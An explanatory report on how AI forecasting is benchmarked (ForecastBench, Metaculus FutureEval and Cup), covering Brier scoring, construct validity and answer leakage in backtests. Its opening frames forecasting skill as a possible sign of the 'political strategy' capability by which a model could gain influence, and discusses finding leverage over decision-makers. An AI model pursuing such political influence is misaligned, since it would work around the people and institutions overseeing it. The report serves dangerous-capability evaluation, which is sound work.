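# Measuring AI models' predictive grasp of institutions and social systems

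## The question and the basic terms

Predictive grasp of institutions and social systems is the ability to assign accurate probabilities to what people, organizations and governments will do. Researchers mainly test AI models for it by asking them to forecast political and economic events or to predict how social-science experiments turned out. People who work on AI safety care about the scores because a high one might mean that a model understands politics well enough to gain influence.

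*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that could let a model do harm on a very large scale, either because someone misuses it or because training has left it with the wrong aims. The list includes "political strategy" as well as cyber-offense, deception and weapons acquisition. The paper defines political strategy as the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, including in situations with many actors and a rich social context. Its example of what this capability could look like is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on questions about global affairs or political negotiations.

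That example is one sentence in a table, and the main text never argues for it, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory of political skill. It is still a natural choice. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluation results to inform a developer's decisions about whether to continue a training run, whether to release the finished model and which safeguards to put around it. They ask for tests that are safe to run, that cover a wide range of difficulty and that ideally yield a number. A forecasting competition fits these criteria well, since it can test the accuracy of a model's probabilities without letting the model act in a real parliament.

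A developer may hold back a harmless model if forecasting scores overstate its political skill, or release a dangerous model, believing it is safe, if the scores understate that skill. Shevlane and colleagues have the second error in mind when they warn against trusting evaluations too much.

Toby Shevlane, the paper's lead author and then a researcher at Google DeepMind, founded the London forecasting company Mantic with Ben Day in 2024, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). He traces the idea to his DeepMind work, for which he needed help predicting world events relevant to AI. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) quotes the company as wanting to predict "the complex world of human affairs". Mantic has worked for the British government, and its customers include a large American company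 that wants likely scenarios for the regulation of its sector, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Predicting the rules is useful to such a company, but it is a different task from getting them changed.

### Four questions about one vote

In an invented example, a seven-member city council will vote next month on whether to rezone farmland for a data centre. Four members nearly always follow the written recommendation of the city's planning director, who has no vote. One supports every development, and two have promised to oppose this one.

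Someone who has never heard of any of these people can give a decent answer to the question *What will happen?* If the council approved 17 of its last 20 rezoning requests, 85% is a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of approval. Reading the local newspaper for an hour might change that estimate a little.

On paper, the council's seven members decide by majority. In practice, the director's recommendation determines the outcome: the council approves the project 5–2 if the director recommends it and refuses it 6–1 if the director recommends against it. If the water utility must also certify the supply before anyone can build, it can stop the project even after the council has approved it. An *organizational map* represents who decides, who can block, who reports to whom and who relies on whom, whether or not it matches the official chart. A retired city clerk might have an excellent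 map and still be unable to predict the vote, because she doesn't know what the director will recommend.

*What would happen if something changed?* The developer could promise to cool the servers with recycled water. If the council's records show that applications with such a promise passed more often, that alone doesn't mean the promise helps. The developers who make these promises may be rich and also hire better lawyers. Statisticians therefore distinguish the chance of approval among applications that happened to include the promise, written P(Y | X), from the chance of approval if somebody adds the promise to this application, written P(Y | do(X)).

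*Leverage* is the change in an outcome that an available action would cause, relative to the time, money or other resources the action takes. Suppose the director has recommended approving the data centre, and an opponent has time to work on only one person. If she wins over one of the five supporters on the council, it still approves the project, 4–3. If she persuades the director to withdraw the recommendation, four votes change. She should therefore talk to the director, who has no vote, provided that the director is open to persuasion. Leverage also allows comparisons between different kinds of action. If a week of meetings with the director would raise the developer's chance of approval by 10 percentage points, and ten weeks of advertising would raise it by 5, the meetings have twenty times the leverage per week of effort.

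These questions overlap, because finding leverage requires some idea of what would follow from each possible choice, and usually of who relies on whom. But the 85% estimate required only a count of past votes, without a map or a theory of cause and effect. And a local lobbyist could know exactly whom to call but be very bad at estimating probabilities.

Entrants in a forecasting competition mostly predict what will happen. Shevlane and his co-authors' definition of political strategy concerns influence, which depends much more on knowing who decides and whose choice would change the result. The best argument for their example is that some forecasting questions are too unusual to answer by counting past votes. To forecast whether three governments will sign a treaty by June, a forecaster may have to work out who can veto it and what each veto holder wants. A good probability would then be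 a by-product of understanding who holds power and what they want. Whether models earn their forecasting scores this way is an empirical question.

### Scoring a probability

A *probability forecast* is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that a forecaster assigns to an event that will clearly either happen or not happen by some date. A single 85% forecast can't be judged right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a data centre an 85% chance of winning approval and it fails to, 85% might still have been a sensible forecast. Scorers therefore need a series of forecasts to assess a forecaster.

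The standard score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were playing the scoring system: under many scoring rules, a forecaster could do better by writing down something other than what he believed. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

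Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i and oᵢ is its outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to the data centre's approval, 60% to the approval of a new bus depot and 10% to the mayor's resignation this year. The council approves the data centre and rejects the depot, and the mayor stays. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. They add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's own version also counted the error on the "no" side, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones for yes-or-no events.)

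The score removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and writes down p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% but writes 100% to look decisive raises her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

A forecaster can also do fairly well while knowing very little. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on the modern one, without any ability to tell a wet day from a dry one. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Similarly, if this council keeps approving 85% of rezoning requests, a forecaster who doesn't know who its members are can say 85% every time and score about 0.13 on the modern scale, roughly half the score from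 always saying 50%.

Two properties of a set of forecasts help to sort this out. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 70% happen 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had stated 80% or more, which is poor calibration. *Resolution* is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't. (Forecasters also speak of "resolving" a question when they settle its answer, which is an unrelated use of the word.)

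A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no resolution. In a stricter city, for example, the council refuses 30 of 100 planning applications. One forecaster gives every application a 30% chance of refusal. She is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, and she scores 0.21. Her colleague gives a 90% chance of refusal to 20 applications that look likely to fail, and the council refuses 18 of them. He gives the other 80 a 15% chance, and the council refuses 12. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.12, and only he can tell applicants anything about their own cases. Writing about rain, Brier similarly noted that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't establish that the forecasts are useful, and that the most useful ones are generally near 0 or 100%.

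### Two families of test

In *event forecasting*, an organizer writes questions about the future, each with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. The model reads a question, sometimes searches for news, and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, the organizer settles the question and scores the forecast. In the summer 2026 round of the Metaculus Cup, an online tournament that CNA covered, entrants forecast the Colombian presidential election and whether one Shakira song would overtake another on the Billboard Hot 100. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI models, works the same way and keeps adding new questions. All of these tests score forecasters on how well they predict an event as outsiders, not on how they would act in it.

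In *experiment prediction*, the model reads a description of a study, including who took part, what the researchers showed them and what they measured. It then predicts the *treatment effect*, which is the average difference in outcome between people who received an intervention and people who didn't. Suppose researchers show 1,000 residents a leaflet about the tax revenue from a data centre and another 1,000 a leaflet about something else, and average support is 56 points in the first group and 52 in the second. The treatment effect is 4 points. A scorer compares predicted with measured effects across many experiments, as in a study of language models in *Nature*. The researchers decide at random who gets which leaflet, so the effect is causal, and experiment prediction therefore comes closer than event forecasting to testing whether a model can predict what would happen if something changed.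 But the people in such a study usually respond one at a time, as members of a large sample, so their average response is weak evidence about a single official such as a planning director.

### When a score is evidence of something else

A Brier score on political questions measures how well a model forecasts those questions. Using the score as a measure of political strategy needs further justification, because the test only involves forecasting. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for this sort of situation.

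*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim about sweating. If somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, rival explanations become relevant. The test may instead pick up academic ambition, since ambitious students take failure hard. The tester then has to check whether high scorers seem tense to their friends, whether they also sweat when their money is threatened, and whether their scores are unrelated to signs of ambition such as career aims.

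When outcome data exist, the easier way to validate a test is to check its scores against them. As Cronbach and Meehl remark, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. But if a block test predicts something he does care about, he can use it without knowing why it works. A safety evaluator could use forecasting scores the same way if she had a long list of models showing each one's score and whether it had gained political influence. She has no such list and would rather not wait for one, so she needs an account of what produces the score.

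Benchmark designers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. They describe a benchmark as a chain in which a *phenomenon* becomes a *task*, a *metric* scores the task, and the score supports a *claim*. In the current example, the phenomenon is political strategy, the task is to put probabilities on world events, the metric is a Brier score, and the claim is that the model could gain influence. The metric is solid, but the step from phenomenon to task looks weakest, partly because political strategy, as defined, has at least two components, modelling other people and planning what to do about them. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately.

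*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) emphasises an even earlier step. It adopts a scheme from social science in which a loose background concept must be made precise, or "systematised", before anyone designs an instrument to measure it. It concludes that the systematic lack of evidence for construct validity leaves many benchmarks largely useless. That seems too harsh for forecasting tests, since they measure forecasting well enough and people pay for forecasts. The criticism is fair for the move from forecasting to political strategy, where the 2023 list supplied a loose concept and a possible instrument but no precise definition to connect them. The four questions about the council vote are one way to fill that gap, since a tester can put each to a model separately.

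She could then check whether the models that forecast well also draw accurate maps and find leverage. A positive correlation wouldn't quite settle the question, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Nearly any two tests, such as forecasting and chemistry, will therefore correlate across a mixed group of models. The correlation would count in favour of the 2023 example only if it held among models of similar general ability.

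## How event-forecasting benchmarks work and what models score

Many claims that AI models now forecast as well as the best humans rest on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe the original design in *ForecastBench*.

### One question from template to score

One of the benchmark's questions is whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher than this month's figure by a given date. Software generated this question by filling in a template with data from ACLED, a database that tracks conflict and protest around the world. Questions generated from a regularly updated data series are called *dataset questions*. Others come from FRED (a large collection of US economic series), Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and DBnomics (which gathers statistics from many agencies).

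*Market questions* come from the prediction markets and forecasting platforms Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People wrote these questions, and most have a public crowd probability. The software favours heavily traded questions because they tend to be of higher quality.

Every night the software adds new questions, records new outcomes and has a small language model sort the questions by topic and discard bad ones. Every two weeks it draws a question set. The original sets had 1,000 questions. Half of these combined two ordinary questions, and the forecaster had to give a probability for each combination of outcomes. Current sets have 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

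The software fixes the question set ten days before the forecasts are due. This leaves time to survey people, but AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline. Nobody knows the answers yet, so no model can have learned them in training. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, cites this as a main strength of the benchmark. Backtests, which test a model on old questions, can't guarantee it.

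Along with the Niger question, the forecaster sees a "freeze value", a relevant number from the day the software built the question set. For this question, it is presumably a recent count of protests. For a market question, it is the crowd's probability, and seeing it helps models a great deal.

Models make eight forecasts for each dataset question, for dates between 7 days and ten years after the due date. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that protests will have risen above the threshold after 7 days and a 35% chance that they will have done so after 90 days. If protests are below the threshold at 7 days but above it at 90, the two forecasts score 0.04 and about 0.42. The original results used horizons of up to 180 days, and the first three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027. So far, the benchmark mostly provides evidence about how well models forecast weeks or months ahead.

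A market question takes one forecast, and the platform eventually settles it. Until then, the software in the original design scored the forecast against the previous day's crowd probability. This makes unsettled questions look easy. A forecast of 45% scores 0.0025 when the crowd probability is 40%, but it will score about 0.20 if the event doesn't happen and 0.30 if it does.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the dataset score and the market score. The human experts answered far more dataset questions than market questions, so each market question counted much more toward their overall score than each dataset question did.

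### Comparing forecasters who never met

Raw Brier scores on different question sets aren't comparable. A forecaster who scores 0.05 on whether various presidents will still be in office next week may be worse than one who scores 0.15 on close elections. This problem is extreme in ForecastBench. The human experts answered their questions in July 2024, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledge in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the latest models have answered none of the same questions.

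To address this, the institute estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from every forecaster's score on it. For market questions, the estimate is the market's own squared error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, shows how this works on the main leaderboard. If the market price was 70% on the day forecasts were due and the event happened, the question's difficulty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a raw score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market.

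Dataset questions have no market price, so the forecasters' own scores have to supply the estimate. The standard tool for this is a *two-way fixed effects* model:

scoreᵢⱼ = aᵢ + dⱼ + error

Here aᵢ is forecaster i's usual level of error and dⱼ is the difficulty of question j. The statistical model can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question if each shares some questions with a third forecaster. Suppose that in 2024 the human experts score 0.10 and Model A scores 0.14 on the same questions. In 2026, on new questions, Model A scores 0.20 and a new Model B scores 0.15. Model A was 0.04 worse than the humans and 0.05 worse than Model B, so Model B is estimated to be 0.01 better than the humans, even though its raw score is worse than theirs.

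That conclusion holds only if Model A was as good in 2026 as in 2024. If it did worse because its knowledge of the world was out of date, the calculation would attribute the decline to harder questions and overrate Model B. The institute guards against this by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, Dominus reports. But a comparison across two years then has to go through several models in turn, and each step adds error.

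### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute changed the scale on which it publishes results. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that hardly anyone can tell whether a gap of 0.017 in Brier score is large, because its units are squared probabilities. Their replacement takes the square root and turns the scale around:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

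The index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, so perfect forecasts score 100% and answering 50% every time scores 50%. At the time, the human experts had a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to 70.7%. (The institute published 70.6%, presumably from the unrounded score.) The best models had a Brier score of 0.103, which converts to 67.9%.

An index of 70.6% means that the forecaster scored as well as someone who gives a probability of 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that doesn't. It isn't the share of questions the forecaster got right. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of every question but has an index of only 51%.

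Taking the square root also weakens the Brier score's incentive to be honest. On a single question, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected index of 58% if she forecasts 70%, but 70% if she forecasts 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed otherwise and corrected themselves after readers objected. This matters little in practice because the institute averages hundreds of Brier scores before taking the root, which nearly eliminates the incentive to exaggerate.

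An adjusted score can be negative, so the institute adds the average difficulty of the whole question pool before taking the square root. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since settled, the human experts had a raw score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. In August 2026 the average difficulty of all market questions was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596 and its square root is 0.244, which gives an index of 75.6, as shown on the leaderboard.

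As a result, a forecaster's index can change without any new forecasts. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported 80.3 for the human experts on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the human figure had dropped to 75.6, though the experts hadn't forecast anything since. Dominus calculated that the average difficulty of the question pool had risen by more than a third, which lowered the index. This doesn't affect rankings on any one day, but a chart of the index over time would be misleading.

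### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

For the original study, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 *superforecasters*, people selected for sustained top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They took the median forecast of each group on 200 ordinary questions and compared it with the forecasts of 17 language models. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
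|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.128 |

The superforecasters beat the best model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly tied with the public overall, but it was better on data series and worse on market questions. The superforecasters' lead was larger when the researchers included paired questions, with the best model, GPT-4o, scoring 0.130 against their 0.076. However, the researchers derived the human figure by treating the two events in each pair as independent, which ignores anything the superforecasters knew about how the events were related.

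By October 2025 the superforecasters' lead had shrunk. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave the best model, GPT-4.5, an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 and called the remaining gap modest. The institute then invited outside teams to enter with any tools they liked. In January 2026, two entries tied for second place, 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. xAI had given an early version of its Grok 4.20 model web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, had built a much more elaborate system in which models break a question into parts, search for news on each, filter what they find and forecast separately before another model reviews the reasoning.

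At that point, a straight-line projection put parity with the superforecasters in November 2026. After the change of scale, the projected date moved to May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 entries now exceeded the human score on a preliminary leaderboard.

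The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the tested direction, would occur by chance 14% of the time. Researchers don't normally treat that as evidence of a difference.

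It isn't evidence of equality either, because a small sample can hide a real difference, and half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from only 57 settled market questions. Dominus estimates their lead over the market price on those questions at 0.017 Brier points, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.035. That interval is about twice as wide as the whole gap between the superforecasters and the best models in January. "Likely reached parity" is a fair summary of these data, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

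### The frozen baseline

*Not So Fast*, published the same month by Good Judgment, makes that last point its main objection, arguing that constantly improving AI systems had caught up with a single snapshot of human forecasters from July 2024. It adds that those forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the outcome.

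The superforecasters forecast each question in one nine-day exercise and never returned to it. They did not work largely alone, because halfway through, Karger and colleagues let them see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. The age of this baseline matters less than it might seem, since the superforecasters had the news of July 2024 when they answered questions about the months that followed. However, the statistical chain that connects their questions to the ones models answer now has aged. Superforecasters might also do better today because they would have AI tools, but a new round would then compare AI with humans who use AI.

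Good Judgment's complaint about the questions may be the more important one here. The institute values market questions because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events. Its examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer both fairly well using sports statistics and climate records, so doing well on them is very little evidence of understanding a government.

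The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by the start of December. In mid-November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still relied on the July finding in stating that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions.

### Live professionals against bots

Metaculus has a new human baseline every season. Its *FutureEval* describes a benchmark with three parts: a leaderboard of models that all get the same prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, and a group of hand-picked professional forecasters who answer some of the tournament questions.

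In the spring 2026 season, ten professionals had three days to answer each question. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so that it wouldn't pick bots for being lucky on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

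The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 76%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.95), or about −5.1. Zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for every season so far. Undoing the logarithm shows how much less probability the bots typically put on the actual outcome:

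| Season | Bot team's score per question | Probability on the actual outcome, relative to professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

The professionals' wins were statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. Their summer 2026 lead of 0.26 points is far from significant (two-sided p = 0.935). If Metaculus used an ordinary t-test, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could easily be 5 points in either direction. The improvement since spring could also easily be noise (p = 0.784). But the jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too big to dismiss, and it agrees with what ForecastBench found using a very different method.

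Professionals did better against the bots in the same summer season when everyone was ranked individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Both the team and individual results can hold because taking the median of a team's forecasts cancels out errors that its members don't share. Ten bots that err in different ways can match ten professionals as a team even if no single bot would beat the best professional. In the spring season, the professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments, which may have made their errors more alike and left less for a median to cancel. Adding more bots doesn't keep improving the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

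### Why an AI could win the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, Hindustan Times reported. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Four startups that had together raised more than $15 million finished behind him.

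An AI won the Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, in the same summer that four professionals beat every bot in another event. Part of the explanation may be who took part. Anybody can enter the Cup, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, while Metaculus picks its professionals for their record.

The Cup also rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth for a long time. Points add up over questions and days, so an entrant who answers everything early and updates constantly has an advantage over a better forecaster with less time. If one entrant earns 10 points on each of 60 questions and another earns 15 on each of 30, the first wins by 600 to 450. A bot can keep forecasting without breaks, which is an advantage for many uses but doesn't mean it has better judgment on a given question.

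*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's earlier analyses, shows how much a bot's percentile can depend on which humans are counted. One of Metaculus's own bots, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3%. Against only the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it again ranked 33rd, which was slightly below the middle. Nearly everyone it had beaten in the full table had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

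Finally, someone ranks first even when the leaders are very close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduced the Cup's leaderboard as of 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588 and two more bots with 557 and 533. In the final standings, a little over two weeks later, an AI had replaced a human in second place. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. That kind of luck matters much less in a head-to-head test between two teams chosen in advance, although such a test can't identify the best individual.

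The Cup is good evidence that a cheap AI system can outperform a large field of keen amateurs over one summer. It is weaker evidence that AI matches the best humans, and FutureEval's direct comparison is a better source for that claim. Astral Codex Ten's phrase "equal or beat" is about right for teams of bots but somewhat overstates how well individual bots do.

Two other live benchmarks score models differently. Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets and reports both a Brier score and how much a bettor would have earned by following each model's probabilities. A model with a worse Brier score can still earn more if it is right where the market is wrong. FutureX often has search agents give an answer, such as a name or a figure, instead of a probability, and those answers can't be used to measure calibration.

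### How much of this is about politics?

Questions about what a particular government or legislature will decide are probably a small minority of ForecastBench's question sets. Half of the 6,435 ordinary questions in the original question bank came from ACLED, but the software drew equally from nine sources to build each set. ACLED, FRED and Yahoo Finance together supplied about a third of a set. A third of those questions concerned conflict and protest, and the rest concerned economic and financial series. In current rounds the three sources would supply 30% of a set, if the five data sources still contribute equally. Market questions add more politics and economics, but the software spreads them as evenly as it can over all subjects, including sport and science.

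FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup are similarly mixed. FutureEval's questions have covered Tesla's quarterly deliveries, the price of petrol and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk. Entrants in the September Cup predicted whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and the price of Brent crude.

ForecastBench's leaderboard splits results only into dataset and market questions, not by subject, so it doesn't show how well systems forecast politics. A system that ties with the superforecasters overall could be worse than them on politics and better on share prices and Wikipedia statistics, or the reverse.

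## What a forecasting score is made of

Two systems can reach the same Brier score in very different ways. One may have found the relevant news and weighed it sensibly, while the other repeated a market price. To learn what a model understands about politics, an evaluator therefore has to find out how much of its score came from leaked answers, other people's forecasts and simple base rates.

### Splitting the Brier score

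In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

A scorer first groups together all forecasts that state the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and q, the share of all events that happened. It is higher when a forecaster sorts events into groups that turn out differently. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Outcome uncertainty is q(1 − q), which depends only on the questions and equals the score of someone who gives every event the probability q.

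The strict city council that refuses 30 of 100 planning applications has an outcome uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table splits the scores of its two forecasters and adds another, who deals only in certainties:

| Stated chance of refusal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every application | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the 20 weak ones, 15% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
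| 100% for the 20 weak ones, 0% for the rest | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is overconfident, and he is wrong about 14 applications (two of the weak ones and 12 of the rest). He still scores much better than the forecaster who always says 30%, because he can tell weak applications from strong ones.

The same thing happens with real models. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI agents that search for evidence before forecasting. The agent built on xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165). The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.131), mainly because its resolution was higher than the Grok agent's (0.073 compared with 0.039).

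Resolution is better evidence of understanding than calibration, but base rates can produce some of it too. Suppose half of a test asks whether heads of government will still be in office next month, which happens 97% of the time, and the other half asks whether share prices will rise, which happens 50% of the time. A forecaster who answers 97% to every question about a leader and 50% to every question about a share has a resolution of 0.055. She scores 0.14, while the best possible score from giving every question the same probability is 0.195. She doesn't need to know anything about any particular leader or company. Forecasters can gain a lot of resolution this way on benchmarks that mix many subjects.

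Without search, general knowledge seems to improve forecasts only a little. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On questions that settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored about 0.216, only 0.024 to 0.033 worse. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, did worse than this baseline. The comparison slightly understates the models' skill, because nobody knows the exact frequency in advance.

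### Leaked answers

Developers like to backtest models on past events because a backtest takes hours, while a live test takes months. But information about the outcome can reach the model through its training data or search results, a problem called *leakage*. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leakage takes so many forms that claims of human-level forecasting deserve caution.

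A small leak can reverse the result of a comparison between a model and human forecasters. In 2024, Phan and colleagues announced that "LLMs are superhuman forecasters" after their system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. If a leaked article had moved the system's forecast from 40% to 97% on just one event that happened, it would have cut the average score by 0.0020, more than the system's lead. Liptay and colleagues note that other researchers have since documented leakage in the method.

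The simplest leak is memory, since a model whose training data include the news of an election doesn't need to forecast it. Tests on published experiments need similar checks, because the paper may be in the training data. Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Zehan Li and colleagues measured a 52% gap in Brier score between forecasts made under such an instruction and forecasts made without the information. The usual remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff, but this is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues treated everything that settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to their four Claude models, although their own list gives later cutoffs for three of them, including one of January 2026. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score of all, so memory probably didn't help the others much.

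Comparing only total Brier scores can also miss the effect of memory. On events from before 2025, a Claude Opus model had a resolution of 0.048, compared with 0.034 on newer ones, as one would expect if it remembered some outcomes. Yet its Brier score was worse on the older events, at 0.207 against 0.193, because its calibration error and the outcome uncertainty were both higher.

Search tools create a greater risk of leaking the answer. A backtest with search usually limits results to pages published before the forecast date, but a page's content may be newer than its date. For example, a sports site can publish a match preview and later replace it with the final score without changing the page's date.

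In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches still reveal the outcome. They took 60 settled questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, repeated earlier searches with each provider's date filter on, and had a language model that knew the outcomes check the results. Results from the search service Exa all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions, compared with 60% for Tavily and 43% for Serper, which returns Google's results. The same check flagged 10% of questions for searches recorded before the events, mostly because the information was already public or the checker made a mistake.

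The effect on scores was large. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with Tavily's live results, but 0.137 with Tavily's date-filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. A developer relying on the Exa backtest would have thought a fairly ordinary forecaster was far better than the market.

A backtest can leak answers even if the model doesn't remember the events and can't search for them. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects only questions that have already settled, and one of them asks whether a minister will resign by the end of 2030. That question could only have settled this early if the minister resigned. A model could learn that long deadlines in such a collection mean "yes".

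### A frozen web

Liptay and colleagues address this problem by freezing the evidence. Their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, consists of 1,417 questions that the research company FutureSearch first asked in October 2025 and settled in December. For each question, the company stored about 10,100 web pages offline. An agent can search and read these pages much as it would use the live web, but it can't find articles written or updated later.

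A larger share of this benchmark's questions are political than of ForecastBench's. About 23% of the questions concern regulation and policy actions, 13% American government and public policy, 11% international security and diplomacy, and 10% court cases and investigations. Researchers can also rerun a question with a different model or prompt and see every search the agent made, which isn't possible in a live tournament, where the news changes between runs.

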